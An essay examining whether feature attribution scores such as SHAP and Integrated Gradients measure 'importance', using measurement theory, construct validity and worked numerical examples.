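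We can observe a model's outputs more exactly than most things in science, but we don't observe that one feature mattered at least as much as another. We can see that one rod is longer than another before assigning numbers to them, so we can tell if the numbers are wrong. With attribution, the ranking of the features usually comes from the scores, so it can't be used to check them. The dummy axiom is a partial exception, but it only identifies features that must score zero.

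The word "unique" also has a different meaning in each theory. A scale uniqueness theorem starts with facts about objects and shows how many sets of numbers fit them. For length, infinitely many sets fit equally well, one for each unit. A characterisation theorem starts with conditions on a scoring rule and shows that only one rule meets them. That rule gives each feature a single number, with no choice of unit because completeness ties the scores to the units of the output. This doesn't make the result stronger than a scale uniqueness theorem's, because it doesn't establish that the number corresponds to anything else.

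*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying measurement theory to AI, starting from the missing relation. For the capability of AI systems, that relation would be "is at least as capable as", and axioms such as transitivity would determine whether a meaningful scale exists. Attribution would need a comparable relation for the parts of an input.

### The preferences that Shapley values represent

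*The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) proves a representation theorem of this kind for the Shapley value. The relation it represents numerically is an agent's preference between positions in games, such as being player 1 in one game or player 3 in another.

van den Brink and Rusinowska (2017), in *The Degree Measure as Utility Function over Positions in Networks*, explain the method. The agent also compares lotteries, such as an even chance of two positions. If the agent can rank all of these consistently and meets two further conditions, then there is a utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred positions and gives a lottery the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of this function are free, as with temperature in Celsius.

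Roth distinguishes ordinary risk, which comes from lotteries, from strategic risk, which comes from dealing with the other players. An agent who is neutral to ordinary risk is indifferent between a lottery over two games and a single game whose payoffs are the corresponding averages. Suppose r players win 1 if they all cooperate and nothing otherwise. An agent who is neutral to strategic risk values being one of them exactly as much as a guaranteed payment of 1/r. Roth proved that the utility of a position in a game equals its Shapley value if and only if the agent is neutral to both.

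Here the conditions describe people's choices, and people can violate them. Someone who expects hard bargaining might value a position in the two-player version at 0.3 instead of 0.5, and Shapley values would misrepresent that person's preferences. Van den Brink and Rusinowska note that the Banzhaf index, an alternative to the Shapley value, represents an agent who is neutral to ordinary risk but dislikes strategic risk. In the three-player version, the Banzhaf index gives each position a value of 1/4, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3.

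A small model shows what Roth's theorem would mean for attribution. Suppose its log-odds are

z = x₁ + 3x₃ + 3x₂x₃

and we explain the input (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros. This is a sum of three unanimity games: 1 for feature 1 alone, 3 for feature 3 alone, and 3 for features 2 and 3 together. The Shapley scores are 1, 1.5 and 4.5.

Feature 1 always adds 1. Feature 2 adds 3 if feature 3 arrives before it and nothing otherwise, so it adds 3 in half the orders. An agent neutral to both ordinary risk and the risk in sharing a joint prize would value feature 2's position at 1.5 and prefer it to feature 1's. An agent who is neutral to ordinary risk but values a half-share in a joint prize of 1 at only 0.3 would value feature 2's position at 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and prefer feature 1's. So the theorem gives "feature 2 scored higher than feature 1" a definite meaning, but as a statement about the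 preferences of an agent with a particular attitude to risk.

Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, measures strategic risk by how much a player's contribution varies with the order in which players join. In one of his games, three players all have a Shapley value of 20. The first player's contribution ranges from 0 to 42 and the third's from 6 to 36, so a cautious agent could reasonably prefer to be the third. Kargin also applies his measure to a study that used Shapley values to divide the risk of heart attack among smoking and three cholesterol levels. There, the variation shows how much the effect of smoking depends on the other factors. But smoking has no preferences and bears no risk, so Roth's interpretation doesn't apply.

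In his 1988 chapter *The expected utility of playing a game*, Roth recalls that when he first taught game theory to graduate students, he was "at a loss to explain precisely what comparisons could meaningfully be made" with the Shapley value.

### Looking for the relation in a network

Perhaps an auditor could take the place of Roth's agent. We could ask the auditor which feature's position in the game they prefer. If the answers met Roth's conditions, Shapley scores would represent those answers and so measure the auditor's preferences. Two auditors with different attitudes to strategic risk could correctly use different scores for the same model.

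Another option is to define the relation by the model's outputs. Say that one feature mattered at least as much as another if switching it on gives at least as high an output as switching the other on, whatever else is present. This is an observation that anyone can make without computing scores. These are the log-odds of the example model for every set of features:

| Features present | Log-odds |
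|---|---|
| None, or 2 only | 0 |
| 1 only, or 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 only | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 |
| All three | 7 |

Feature 3 mattered at least as much as feature 2, since it gives 3 alone and 4 with feature 1, while feature 2 gives 0 alone and 1 with feature 1. Feature 3 also mattered at least as much as feature 1, since it gives 3 alone and 6 with feature 2, while feature 1 gives 1 in both cases.

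Feature 1 gives more than feature 2 when each is alone (1 against 0), but less when each is alongside feature 3 (4 against 6). Neither matters at least as much as the other in both comparisons, so for this network the relation fails the first axiom for length, that any two objects can be compared.

The Shapley value agrees with the relation wherever the relation applies. For features 1 and 2, it averages the two comparisons, +1 and −2, so feature 1 scores 0.5 lower than feature 2. This is a sensible compromise, but the equal weights come from Shapley's axioms, and nothing in the network determines them.

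Conjoint measurement offers a more promising relation, the order of the model's outputs over all combinations of feature values. In a logistic regression, each value of a feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If several features vary continuously, the order of the outputs satisfies the cancellation axioms and determines the scale on which the features add up. That scale is the log-odds, up to a choice of zero point and unit. The difference between each feature's contribution and its contribution at the baseline is then fixed except for the unit, and it equals the feature's single-baseline Shapley score. So for these models, the scores do represent a structure in the function, and the outputs could have shown that this structure was absent.

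The example model doesn't have this structure. Switching feature 2 on changes nothing when feature 3 is off, but raises the log-odds from 3 to 6 when feature 3 is on. This violates single cancellation, because if the features' effects add up, a change that makes no difference in one setting can't make one in another. No rescaling of the output would fix this. Most neural networks also contain interactions, and capturing them is one of the main reasons to use a network instead of a logistic regression. The case for treating the scores as measurements is therefore strongest for models so simple that people can read the contributions from the coefficients.

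### Statements that survive a change of scale

A scale uniqueness theorem also determines which statements about the numbers are worth making. A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense that Ferrante and colleagues use, if its truth doesn't change under any permitted change of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the changes they permit:

| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | What they preserve |
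|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | code numbers for countries | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different |
| Ordinal | hardness of minerals | any increasing function | order |
| Interval | Celsius | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | ratios of differences |
| Ratio | length | multiplying by a positive number | ratios |

20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C in any meaningful sense, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, whose ratio is 1.36. But the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, since both are 18 °F.

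These distinctions can affect published results. Ferrante and colleagues studied common measures of search engine performance, many of which lack the equal intervals that averages and standard significance tests assume. Converting the measures to interval scales changed about 25 percent of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. Researchers still disagree about whether Stevens's scale types should restrict which statistics people use.

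Attribution is simplest when the model's output is on an interval scale. Shapley scores are averages of differences in output, so adding a constant to the output does not change them, and multiplying the output by 2 doubles them all. "Feature 2 mattered more than feature 1" and "feature 3 mattered three times as much as feature 2" are therefore both meaningful.

But people often want to explain a probability, and converting log-odds to a probability stretches some differences and shrinks others. The conversion never changes the order of the outputs, so a bank can rank applicants by either number and reject the same people. The scores for the example model change considerably:

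| Output to explain | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability | 0.121 | 0.013 | 0.365 |
| Rejection if log-odds exceed 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rejection if log-odds exceed 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Features 1 and 2 swap ranks between the first two rows. Feature 2 has an effect only if feature 3 is on, and the probability is then already 0.953, so adding feature 2 can raise it only to 0.998. Feature 1, when added first, raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731. The claim that feature 3 mattered three times as much as feature 2 also fails for the probability, where the ratio is about 28.

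Integrated Gradients has the same problem. It gives the same three scores as the Shapley value on log-odds, but about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.34 on probability.

The last two rows explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. With a low cutoff, either feature 1 or feature 3 is enough for rejection, and feature 2 is irrelevant. With a high cutoff, rejection requires both feature 2 and feature 3, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

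The statement "Feature 3 mattered at least as much as either of the others" is true in all four rows, and it would be true for any other output that never falls when the log-odds rise. This is because feature 3 gave at least as high an output as either of the others, whatever else was present. Some rankings of features are therefore meaningful even if only the order of the outputs is meaningful, but a list of Shapley scores doesn't show which rankings these are.

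Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar conflicts in two common statistical models, logit and probit. Each calculates a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability. For an applicant who is average on both of two independent features, the Shapley scores for the weighted sum are zero. But if the model gives an average applicant a probability above one half, both scores for the probability are positive. With a constant term of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their probit formulas give scores of about 0.135 and 0.048. Learning that the applicant is average doesn't change the expected weighted sum, but it rules out extreme values, which changes the expected probability. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation, because the scores depend on which output people use.

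One could object that converting log-odds to a probability isn't a permitted change of scale. Probabilities have a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so measurement theorists place them on an absolute scale, which permits no changes. On this view, it is true both that feature 2 mattered more for the log-odds and that feature 1 mattered more for the probability. As with different value functions, the scores are answers to different questions, and they are usable if people name the output each time. But a sentence such as "the model relied more on feature 2 than on feature 1" doesn't name an output, so for this model its truth depends on which output the reader has in mind.

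### Merging two features

Lengths get their additive structure from joining rods, so we can ask what happens to attribution scores when we join features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three features are all on and 0 otherwise. With all three on and a baseline of zeros, this is a unanimity game, so each feature scores 1/3.

If we treat features 2 and 3 as one feature that is either entirely present or entirely absent, the game becomes a unanimity game for two players, and feature 1's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The merged feature also scores 1/2, although its parts scored 2/3 in total. Feature 1, the function, the input and the baseline are all unchanged. By contrast, gluing two rods together gives a rod as long as both combined and doesn't change the length of a third.

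People often make such choices. A table can store a date as one column or as separate columns for day and month, and a language model's tokenizer might keep a word whole or split it. Methods that score groups of pixels or whole sentences require someone to draw the boundaries. The choice doesn't always affect the other scores. Merging features 2 and 3 in the log-odds example leaves feature 1's score at 1 and gives the pair 6, the sum of 1.5 and 4.5, because feature 1 doesn't interact with either of them. The other scores change when the merged features share an interaction with a feature outside the group.

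Integrated Gradients does better here. If the three-feature model is a product, x₁ × x₂ × x₃, each feature again scores 1/3. Grouping features 2 and 3 adds their scores, so the pair gets 2/3 and feature 1 keeps its 1/3. But if someone replaces the two features with a single number equal to their product, Integrated Gradients also gives 1/2 each to feature 1 and the new number.

So "feature 1 accounted for a third of the output" is partly a statement about how someone divided the input into features. Once that division is fixed, the number is definite. Some divisions are more natural than others, but the axioms don't help choose one because they apply to any list of features.

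### If the representational theory is wrong

Some philosophers reject the representational theory or consider it seriously incomplete, so the comparison with length needs to hold up without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joel Michell's realist alternative to the representational theory. Michell holds that numbers are ratios between quantities, and that measuring a rod means estimating a ratio that exists whether or not anyone has compared the rod with others. On this view, measurement doesn't represent anything. Realism requires more than the representational theory does, because if contribution is a quantity in Michell's sense, there must be a fact about how many times larger feature 3's contribution is than feature 2's. In the example model, the ratio is 3 for log-odds and 28 for probability, and nothing in the network or the axioms indicates that either is the true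 ratio.

Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, accepts that the representational theory achieved a great deal in setting out axioms for scales, but argues that it neglected accuracy, error and calibration, which take up much of the work of real measurement. He describes a newer approach in which scientists refine a concept and its instruments together. In the nineteenth century, for example, scientists based the temperature standard on the expansion of air after detailed experiments on the reproducibility of readings from thermometers with different fluids. Attribution researchers could likewise begin with a rough idea of importance and several imperfect methods, then improve both. They would need experiments to do this, and a proof about scoring rules can't replace them.

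In a 2021 paper that Rizza discusses, Tal criticised two "myths" he saw in measurement theory. One is that scientists must find the structure of an attribute in raw, non-numerical data before they assign numbers. The other is that they can detect quantitative structure only by matching such data to numbers. Rizza agrees that much of physics doesn't work like this, but denies that the theory requires either belief. He points to models in which researchers start with the numbers people assign to sounds and test whether those numbers contain a consistent ordering of intervals. He also argues that the theory is better seen as a collection of tools for particular scientific problems than as a foundation for all measurement.

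Rizza's defence matters for attribution because the data about a network's behaviour are usually numerical from the start. If measurement theory required non-numerical observations, attribution would fail simply because its data are numerical. On Rizza's account, researchers can start with the outputs, as in the cancellation test above, and ask what structure they contain. They still have to state what the scores are supposed to encode and test whether the outputs contain it.

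Other views of measurement are more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevens counted any consistent, non-random rule for assigning numerals to things as measurement in a broad sense. SHAP meets this standard, but so does a rule that scores each feature by its column number. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so length measured with rods and length measured with light pulses are strictly two concepts. By the same reasoning, "Shapley contribution" and "Integrated Gradients contribution" are two concepts, and each method is correct about its own concept by definition. Line 3 of the argument would then hold, but only because "correct" would mean "calculated as specified", which doesn't support line 4.

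Failing the representational test also does not show that attribution scores are worthless. Vessonen, in *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement*, argues that the representational theory and psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological tests, are both partial approaches that deal with different aspects of measurement. A score could lack a representation theorem and still be supported by good evidence of the kind psychologists collect for their tests.

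## Construct validity and the attribute called importance

Psychologists have long had to defend measurements that no representation theorem supports. Two people's anxiety can't be physically added together as lengths can, and there is no outside standard to check an anxiety questionnaire against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to argue about such cases in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They called the attribute behind a test a construct and asked what evidence would justify reading the scores as a measure of it.

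Lundberg and Lee offered SHAP values as a measure of feature importance, and most users read them that way. So we can ask whether the values measure importance, just as psychologists ask whether an anxiety test measures anxiety.

### A theory around the score

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If people use X only to predict sweating, there is nothing to interpret. But if someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. More findings are needed to decide between these interpretations. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt a student's thinking. It hardly correlates with social class or career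 aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both.

A theory of anxiety connects these findings. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that link the construct to observations and to other constructs. The laws can be rough. Borsboom, in his doctoral thesis *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, says that psychology mostly has "nomological sketchwork". But without any laws, there is nothing to test. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "a discourse without data" can't establish construct validity.

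Importance has a sketch at best. We could try to fill it in with laws like these:

- Changing a more important feature changes the output more than changing a less important one.
- If developers retrain a model without an important feature, its predictions get worse.
- If developers build a model to rely on a feature, that feature is important to it.

Shapley scores violate the first law in the loan-denial example, where credit use scores lower than delinquency but correcting credit use reduces the risk more than correcting delinquency does. The second law fails whenever another feature carries the same information. The next section describes tests with known answers, which are based on the third law.

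Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theory of the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either. Sundararajan and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in tests that altered pixels, and turned to axioms instead. Cronbach and Meehl treat the ambiguity as normal and recommend making predictions of very different kinds, so that no rival explanation is likely to account for all the successes. Testing these predictions takes much longer than proving a theorem, but it could show that the scores don't measure importance, which Shapley's theorem cannot do.

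Mathematical analysis can provide evidence against the claim that a score measures a particular attribute. For example, psychologists measured empathy by asking judges to predict how someone they had briefly observed would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how the judge perceives anybody, so high scores weren't evidence of an ability to read particular people. Similarly, analysing an attribution formula can reveal that a score mixes several things together, but it can't establish that the score measures what users want.

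### Agreement between unlike methods

If two tests measure the same trait, their scores should agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call this convergent validity. They add that tests of different traits should agree less, a requirement called discriminant validity that researchers often neglected.

They reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren to show why the second requirement matters. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the agreement between the ratings came from the method of rating. Someone who saw only the 0.74 correlation might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

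The methods also have to differ enough for their agreement to count as strong evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two SHAP runs with different background rows is at the reliability end. Li's comparison of SHAP with LIME isn't much closer to the validity end, because both methods fit an additive summary to a model that was already additive in its log-odds. Reliability can also mislead, as when Hwang and colleagues' runs with cluster centres agreed closely with one another but not with the full-data answer.

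Campbell and Fiske's test is a table of correlations among at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. To apply it to attribution, suppose a bank has two linear models with the same large set of features, one estimating the risk of default and the other the chance of early repayment. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose also that every coefficient in both models, and every applicant's distance from the baseline on every feature, is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero.

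The two "traits" are importance to the default model and importance to the repayment model. The three methods are the single-baseline Shapley value, Integrated Gradients with the same baseline, and the plain gradient, which in a linear model is just the coefficient. These are the correlations between the sizes of the scores, ignoring signs, across all features and applicants:

| | Shapley, default | Shapley, repayment | IG, default | IG, repayment | Gradient, default |
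|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, repayment | 0.39 | | | | |
| IG, default | **1.00** | 0.39 | | | |
| IG, repayment | 0.39 | **1.00** | 0.39 | | |
| Gradient, default | **0.62** | 0 | **0.62** | 0 | |
| Gradient, repayment | 0 | **0.62** | 0 | **0.62** | 0 |

The bold numbers compare different methods on the same model. Campbell and Fiske want them to be well above zero, higher than the correlations that share neither model nor method, and ideally higher than those that share only the method. All the bold numbers pass. (A fourth requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.)

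For a linear model, Shapley and Integrated Gradients both reduce to the coefficient times the distance from the baseline, so the correlation of 1.00 isn't agreement between independent methods. The 0.39 is an effect of method alone. The models have nothing in common, but both sets of scores include the applicant's distance from the baseline, so a feature on which an applicant is unusual tends to score as important in both.

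Whether this is a fault depends on what "importance" means. Distance from the baseline accounts for about 39 percent of the variance in the sizes of the Shapley scores. If importance is a property of the model, that 39 percent is contamination. If importance means how much a feature moved this applicant's estimate, distance is part of the attribute, and the gradient is the poor measure because it leaves distance out. Campbell and Fiske similarly point out that a habit in answering questionnaires, such as a tendency to agree with everything, may be unwanted by one researcher but the trait another wants to study.

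The correlations are the same on either reading, so a paper could report this table as a success without choosing between them. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is construct validation valid?*, found something similar in research on well-being. They accept the logic of weighing diverse evidence about a construct, but argue that the field is "theory avoidant" in practice, because researchers run a narrow set of statistical tests and largely ignore the philosophical question of what well-being is.

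### One attribute or several

In *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, Stone distinguishes construct validity, a feature of a measure relative to a construct, from construct legitimacy, a feature of the construct itself. Psychologists often confuse the two. A better attribution method might improve validity, but no method can fix "importance" if it is a poor construct.

Measures that share a name may not measure the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. On that evidence, there was no separate attribute of social intelligence for the test to measure.

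Importance seems to have the opposite problem of too many attributes. Take the log-odds model from the previous section, x₁ + 3x₃ + 3x₂x₃, with all three features on and a baseline of zeros:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise if only this feature goes on | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fall if only this feature goes off | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley score | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Either of the first two rows could reasonably be called "importance". Feature 1 scores higher than feature 2 in one and lower in the other. Each feature's Shapley score is exactly halfway between its values in those rows, here because no interaction involves more than two features. A reader who sees only the Shapley scores, 1 and 1.5, can't recover either of the other rows, so this is the kind of mixture that Cronbach and Meehl warn about in their empathy example.

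The attributes can even be negatively correlated. In the loan denial, the four Shapley scores are 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, while correcting each factor alone lowers the risk by 3, 2.5, 4 and 4, a correlation of −0.75. The example shows that two methods could each measure their own quantity perfectly and still disagree badly. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Shanklin and colleagues built it to separate the two quantities.

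Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations when two methods fail to converge: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. Disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Because SHAP's rankings often differed from rankings based on guaranteed predictions, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé concluded that SHAP was misleading. But the rankings would also differ if "which features moved the output from its average" and "which features guarantee the output" were different attributes that happen to agree on simple data such as the iris dataset.

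One way to make progress is to test each method against its own predictions. A ranking based on guarantees predicts that the output won't change if we fix the relevant features and vary the rest. If the output does change, the ranking is wrong. A score for switching one feature off predicts a particular fall in the output. The Shapley score is harder to refute because it predicts only an average over many altered inputs, and a user will rarely observe anything that corresponds to that average.

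### What causes the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives much less weight to correlations. It says that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation research should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores.

Psychologists struggle to trace how anxiety leads a person to tick a box, but attribution researchers can read the program that calculates SHAP values. It runs the model on altered inputs and combines the outputs. The scores depend only on those outputs, the reference data, the settings and random sampling. So if developers retrain a credit model and its response to delinquency becomes steeper, the scores can change as a result. This makes the causal condition plausible for attributes of the input-output function.

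Attribution scores that satisfy implementation invariance are not valid measurements of a network's internal steps. A change to those steps affects the scores only through its effect on the network's outputs, and any other change with the same effect on the outputs would affect the scores in the same way.

The first condition set by Borsboom and colleagues, that the attribute exists, is harder to judge. Switching feature 2 off in the example above does lower the log-odds by 3, but its Shapley score of 1.5 is an average over orders in which features arrive, and the network receives all its features at once. The attribute arguably exists as a mathematical property of the function, and that is probably enough to meet the condition, as long as people don't treat the orders as stages in the network's computation.

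### Validity for a stated use

Other theorists think that requiring the attribute to exist is too strict. Michael Kane holds that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and that validating it means evaluating the argument for that use. An entrance exam serves its purpose if students who do well on it tend to do well after admission, whether or not "academic ability" exists. Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the non-existent*, builds a "validity-first" account on this idea. Researchers first establish that tests are useful for particular purposes, then develop theories of why, and only then decide whether the constructs in those theories exist. Larroulet Philippi also argues that no account of validity can succeed without referring to a specific research purpose.

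Attribution scores have their best chance of being valid on this account, though the same scores could be valid for one use and invalid for another. If engineers find more bugs with SHAP than without it, the scores are valid for finding bugs, and nobody needs to define importance first. Using the scores to write a rejection letter requires a different argument, one that leads from the scores to a ranking of factors, from the ranking to the stated reasons, and from the reasons to something the applicant can check or change. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the last step fails because the letter never mentions the credit-use figure that might be a clerical error.

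A measure can also become less useful when people try to improve their scores on it. Zhao discusses a case in which premedical students choose science courses over humanities to raise their scores on the medical school admission test, and the test then gets worse at identifying who will do well. A lender who knows that auditors check SHAP scores has a similar incentive to make its model look fair. Slack and others showed that this is possible by building discriminatory models whose KernelSHAP scores look fair.

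*Rethinking psychological measurement validity* (2026) distinguishes a procedure's validity potential from the realised validity of particular scores. A study showing that SHAP helps engineers would be evidence of its validity potential. It would provide little evidence that the scores were valid for the applicant in Hwang and colleagues' tests whose top three reasons changed completely between two runs on the same model.

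In Zhao's ordering, a claim about how a model reasons comes near the end, after a range of valid uses and a theory that explains them. The uniqueness argument goes directly from the axioms to the same claim.

### The operationalist reply

A defender of SHAP can reject the demand for construct validation by saying that a Shapley score measures the Shapley value of a stated game. Once the model, the input, the output to explain, the list of features and the value function are fixed, arithmetic determines the score. On this view, the only thing left to check is whether the program calculated it accurately.

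This is Bridgman's view of measurement, known as operationalism. According to Borsboom, its core claim is that a concept has no "surplus meaning" beyond the observations. The psychologist Edwin Boring applied it to intelligence in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test.

The reply has several advantages: the score is definite, anyone can check it, and two attribution methods that disagree are no more in conflict than a mean and a median. It also works better for Shapley scores than it did for intelligence, because some useful conclusions can be proved without a validation study. With a fixed baseline, a nonzero score shows that the function uses the feature. In a linear model, the score is how much the output would change if the feature returned to its baseline value.

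An operationalist can draw only the conclusions that follow from the definition of the score. "Delinquency has a Shapley value of 3 in the game defined by this approved applicant" follows from that definition. "The model reasoned mainly from the delinquency" has surplus meaning, because it also implies something about what happens inside the network and perhaps about how the model would treat other applicants. An operationalist who uses the word "reasoning" has therefore abandoned operationalism and needs evidence for those implications. Chunta and colleagues asked whether their heart model's "reasoning" had transferred to other hospitals, but a consistent operationalist could have reported only whether the scores were similar there.

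Few users would be satisfied with that. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor rarely wants an anxiety test just to forecast sweaty palms. Clients face new situations for which nobody has measured the test's correlation, so the counsellor has to rely on what is already known about anxiety in general. A rejected borrower who wonders what would happen after paying off a credit card is in the same position.

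Campbell and Fiske object that a single procedure is compatible with endless interpretations. They compare relying on one procedure to viewing a distorted room from a fixed point with one eye, where many differently shaped rooms would produce the same image. A second viewpoint rules out most of those rooms. They keep the operationalist's insistence on explicit procedures but want at least two very different ones for each concept, an approach they call "multiple operationalism".

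### A defence of post-hoc explanation

Philosophers have also defended explanations that only approximate a model. Attribution is post-hoc, meaning it explains a trained model instead of requiring the model to be simple in the first place. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that such explanations can produce scientific knowledge despite their faults.

Oh distinguishes a natural phenomenon, the model that approximates it, and the explanation that approximates the model. Critics usually judge an explanation by how closely it matches the model. But scientists often care more about the phenomenon, and an imperfect explanation can suggest a hypothesis for them to test in the world.

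Two philosophical arguments support this. The first is that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can fully explain how the process works. Oh draws on Juan Durán's "computational reliabilism", which bases reliability on how robust the algorithms are, what role they play in scientific practice, and how scientific communities come to accept them. The second is that deep networks are too complicated to understand without simplification. If every part of an explanation had to be true, people could understand very little about these networks, yet scientists routinely learn from simplified models. Oh also cites Emily Sullivan's argument that an opaque model can help people understand a phenomenon if enough empirical evidence links the two.

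Chen and colleagues' simulated gene search provides a good defence of using attribution to generate hypotheses. The conditional scores were an inaccurate description of the model but would still have helped a biologist.

Oh's argument doesn't extend to claims about the model's reasoning, and Oh doesn't say that it does. Oh suggests that interpretability aims for factual explanations of a model's behaviour, while understanding a phenomenon may not need the same degree of truth. The argument covers only supervised models built for science and excludes generative ones. It also assumes that properly validated methods can produce testable insights, so it can't replace validation. For a rejected borrower, the bank's model is itself the phenomenon to be understood, so no further fact about the world could make up for a wrong account of the model.

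### Validity types for claims about circuits

Researchers who look inside networks face a version of this problem too, because they often claim that a circuit, a small set of a network's components, carries out a particular computation. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, applies the theory of validity to these claims. It distinguishes five types of validity. Four come from the methodology of social science and medicine, as *The Five Validity Types* explains, and the fifth covers the account researchers give of the circuit.

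Its case study examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others, called "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output.

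| Type | Question | Verdict on the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the claimed thing a coherent concept? | Partial |
| Internal | Does the evidence show that these parts do the computation? | Causally suggestive |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the conditions tested? | Weak |
| Measurement | Can we trust the instrument? | Partial |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the story? | Strong |

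The main evidence is that the 26 heads alone recover 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name when the researchers replace the activity of everything else with its average. When they disable the rest in other ways, the figure falls below 50 percent. Other researchers have found different sets of heads that do about as well. The case study also attempts a Campbell and Fiske table. Two ways of identifying the circuit overlap by an estimated 0.61, where 1 would mean identical sets of heads. The table has no comparisons with other circuits, so 0.61 could reflect either this circuit or a tendency of the two methods to pick the same heads for everything.

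The framework's *Dependency Order* rule, which applies directly to attribution, requires researchers to define a construct independently of the components their search procedure finds. If "importance" just means whatever SHAP returns, SHAP can't fail to find it. The framework also separates observable terms from theoretical ones. Researchers can observe that a head pushes the output towards a certain name, but "name mover" is a theoretical label that implies a more general role. Going from "delinquency scored 3" to "the model relied on delinquency" is also a step from the observable to the theoretical, though circuit researchers can at least look for support for their label in the head's weights.

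The framework is still rough. Its case study rates the interpretive evidence as strong but finds no valid evidence for the step-by-step algorithm that the story describes. It also gives 87 percent as both the performance of the circuit alone and the loss when researchers disable the circuit, though these come from different experiments. The framework's pages are also inconsistent about whether "triangulated" is a higher verdict than "mechanistically supported".

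## Testing whether attribution scores track model behaviour

Attribution scores are easier to test than most psychological measures, because anyone with access to a network can run it on as many inputs as they like. Researchers have checked whether the scores help people predict what a model will do when an input changes. They have also trained networks that had to rely on a known feature and checked whether the scores identify it. In other tests, they scrambled networks to remove everything learned and checked whether the scores changed.

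### Guessing which way the output will move

Suppose a rejected borrower has the attribution scores but can't run the model, and wants to know whether using slightly less credit would lower the estimated risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats questions like this as hypothesis tests. One hypothesis might be that the output rises when the feature rises a little, and the other that it falls. A test is any rule that uses the scores to pick a hypothesis, possibly with some randomness.

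A rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it answers "rises". Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it answers "falls". Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two numbers add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way. The theorem is that if an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, no rule based on its scores can get the sum above 1.

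The proof needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not limit its behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces satisfy this, and ReLU networks can compute them. Second, the baseline, or at least part of the reference population, must lie outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses are about.

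A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare these two models, each made of two straight lines:

Rising at 1: f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.5

Falling at 1: g(x) = 0.5 − |x − 0.5|

| | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output at 1 (input to explain) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
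| Attribution score | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at 1 | 1 | −1 |

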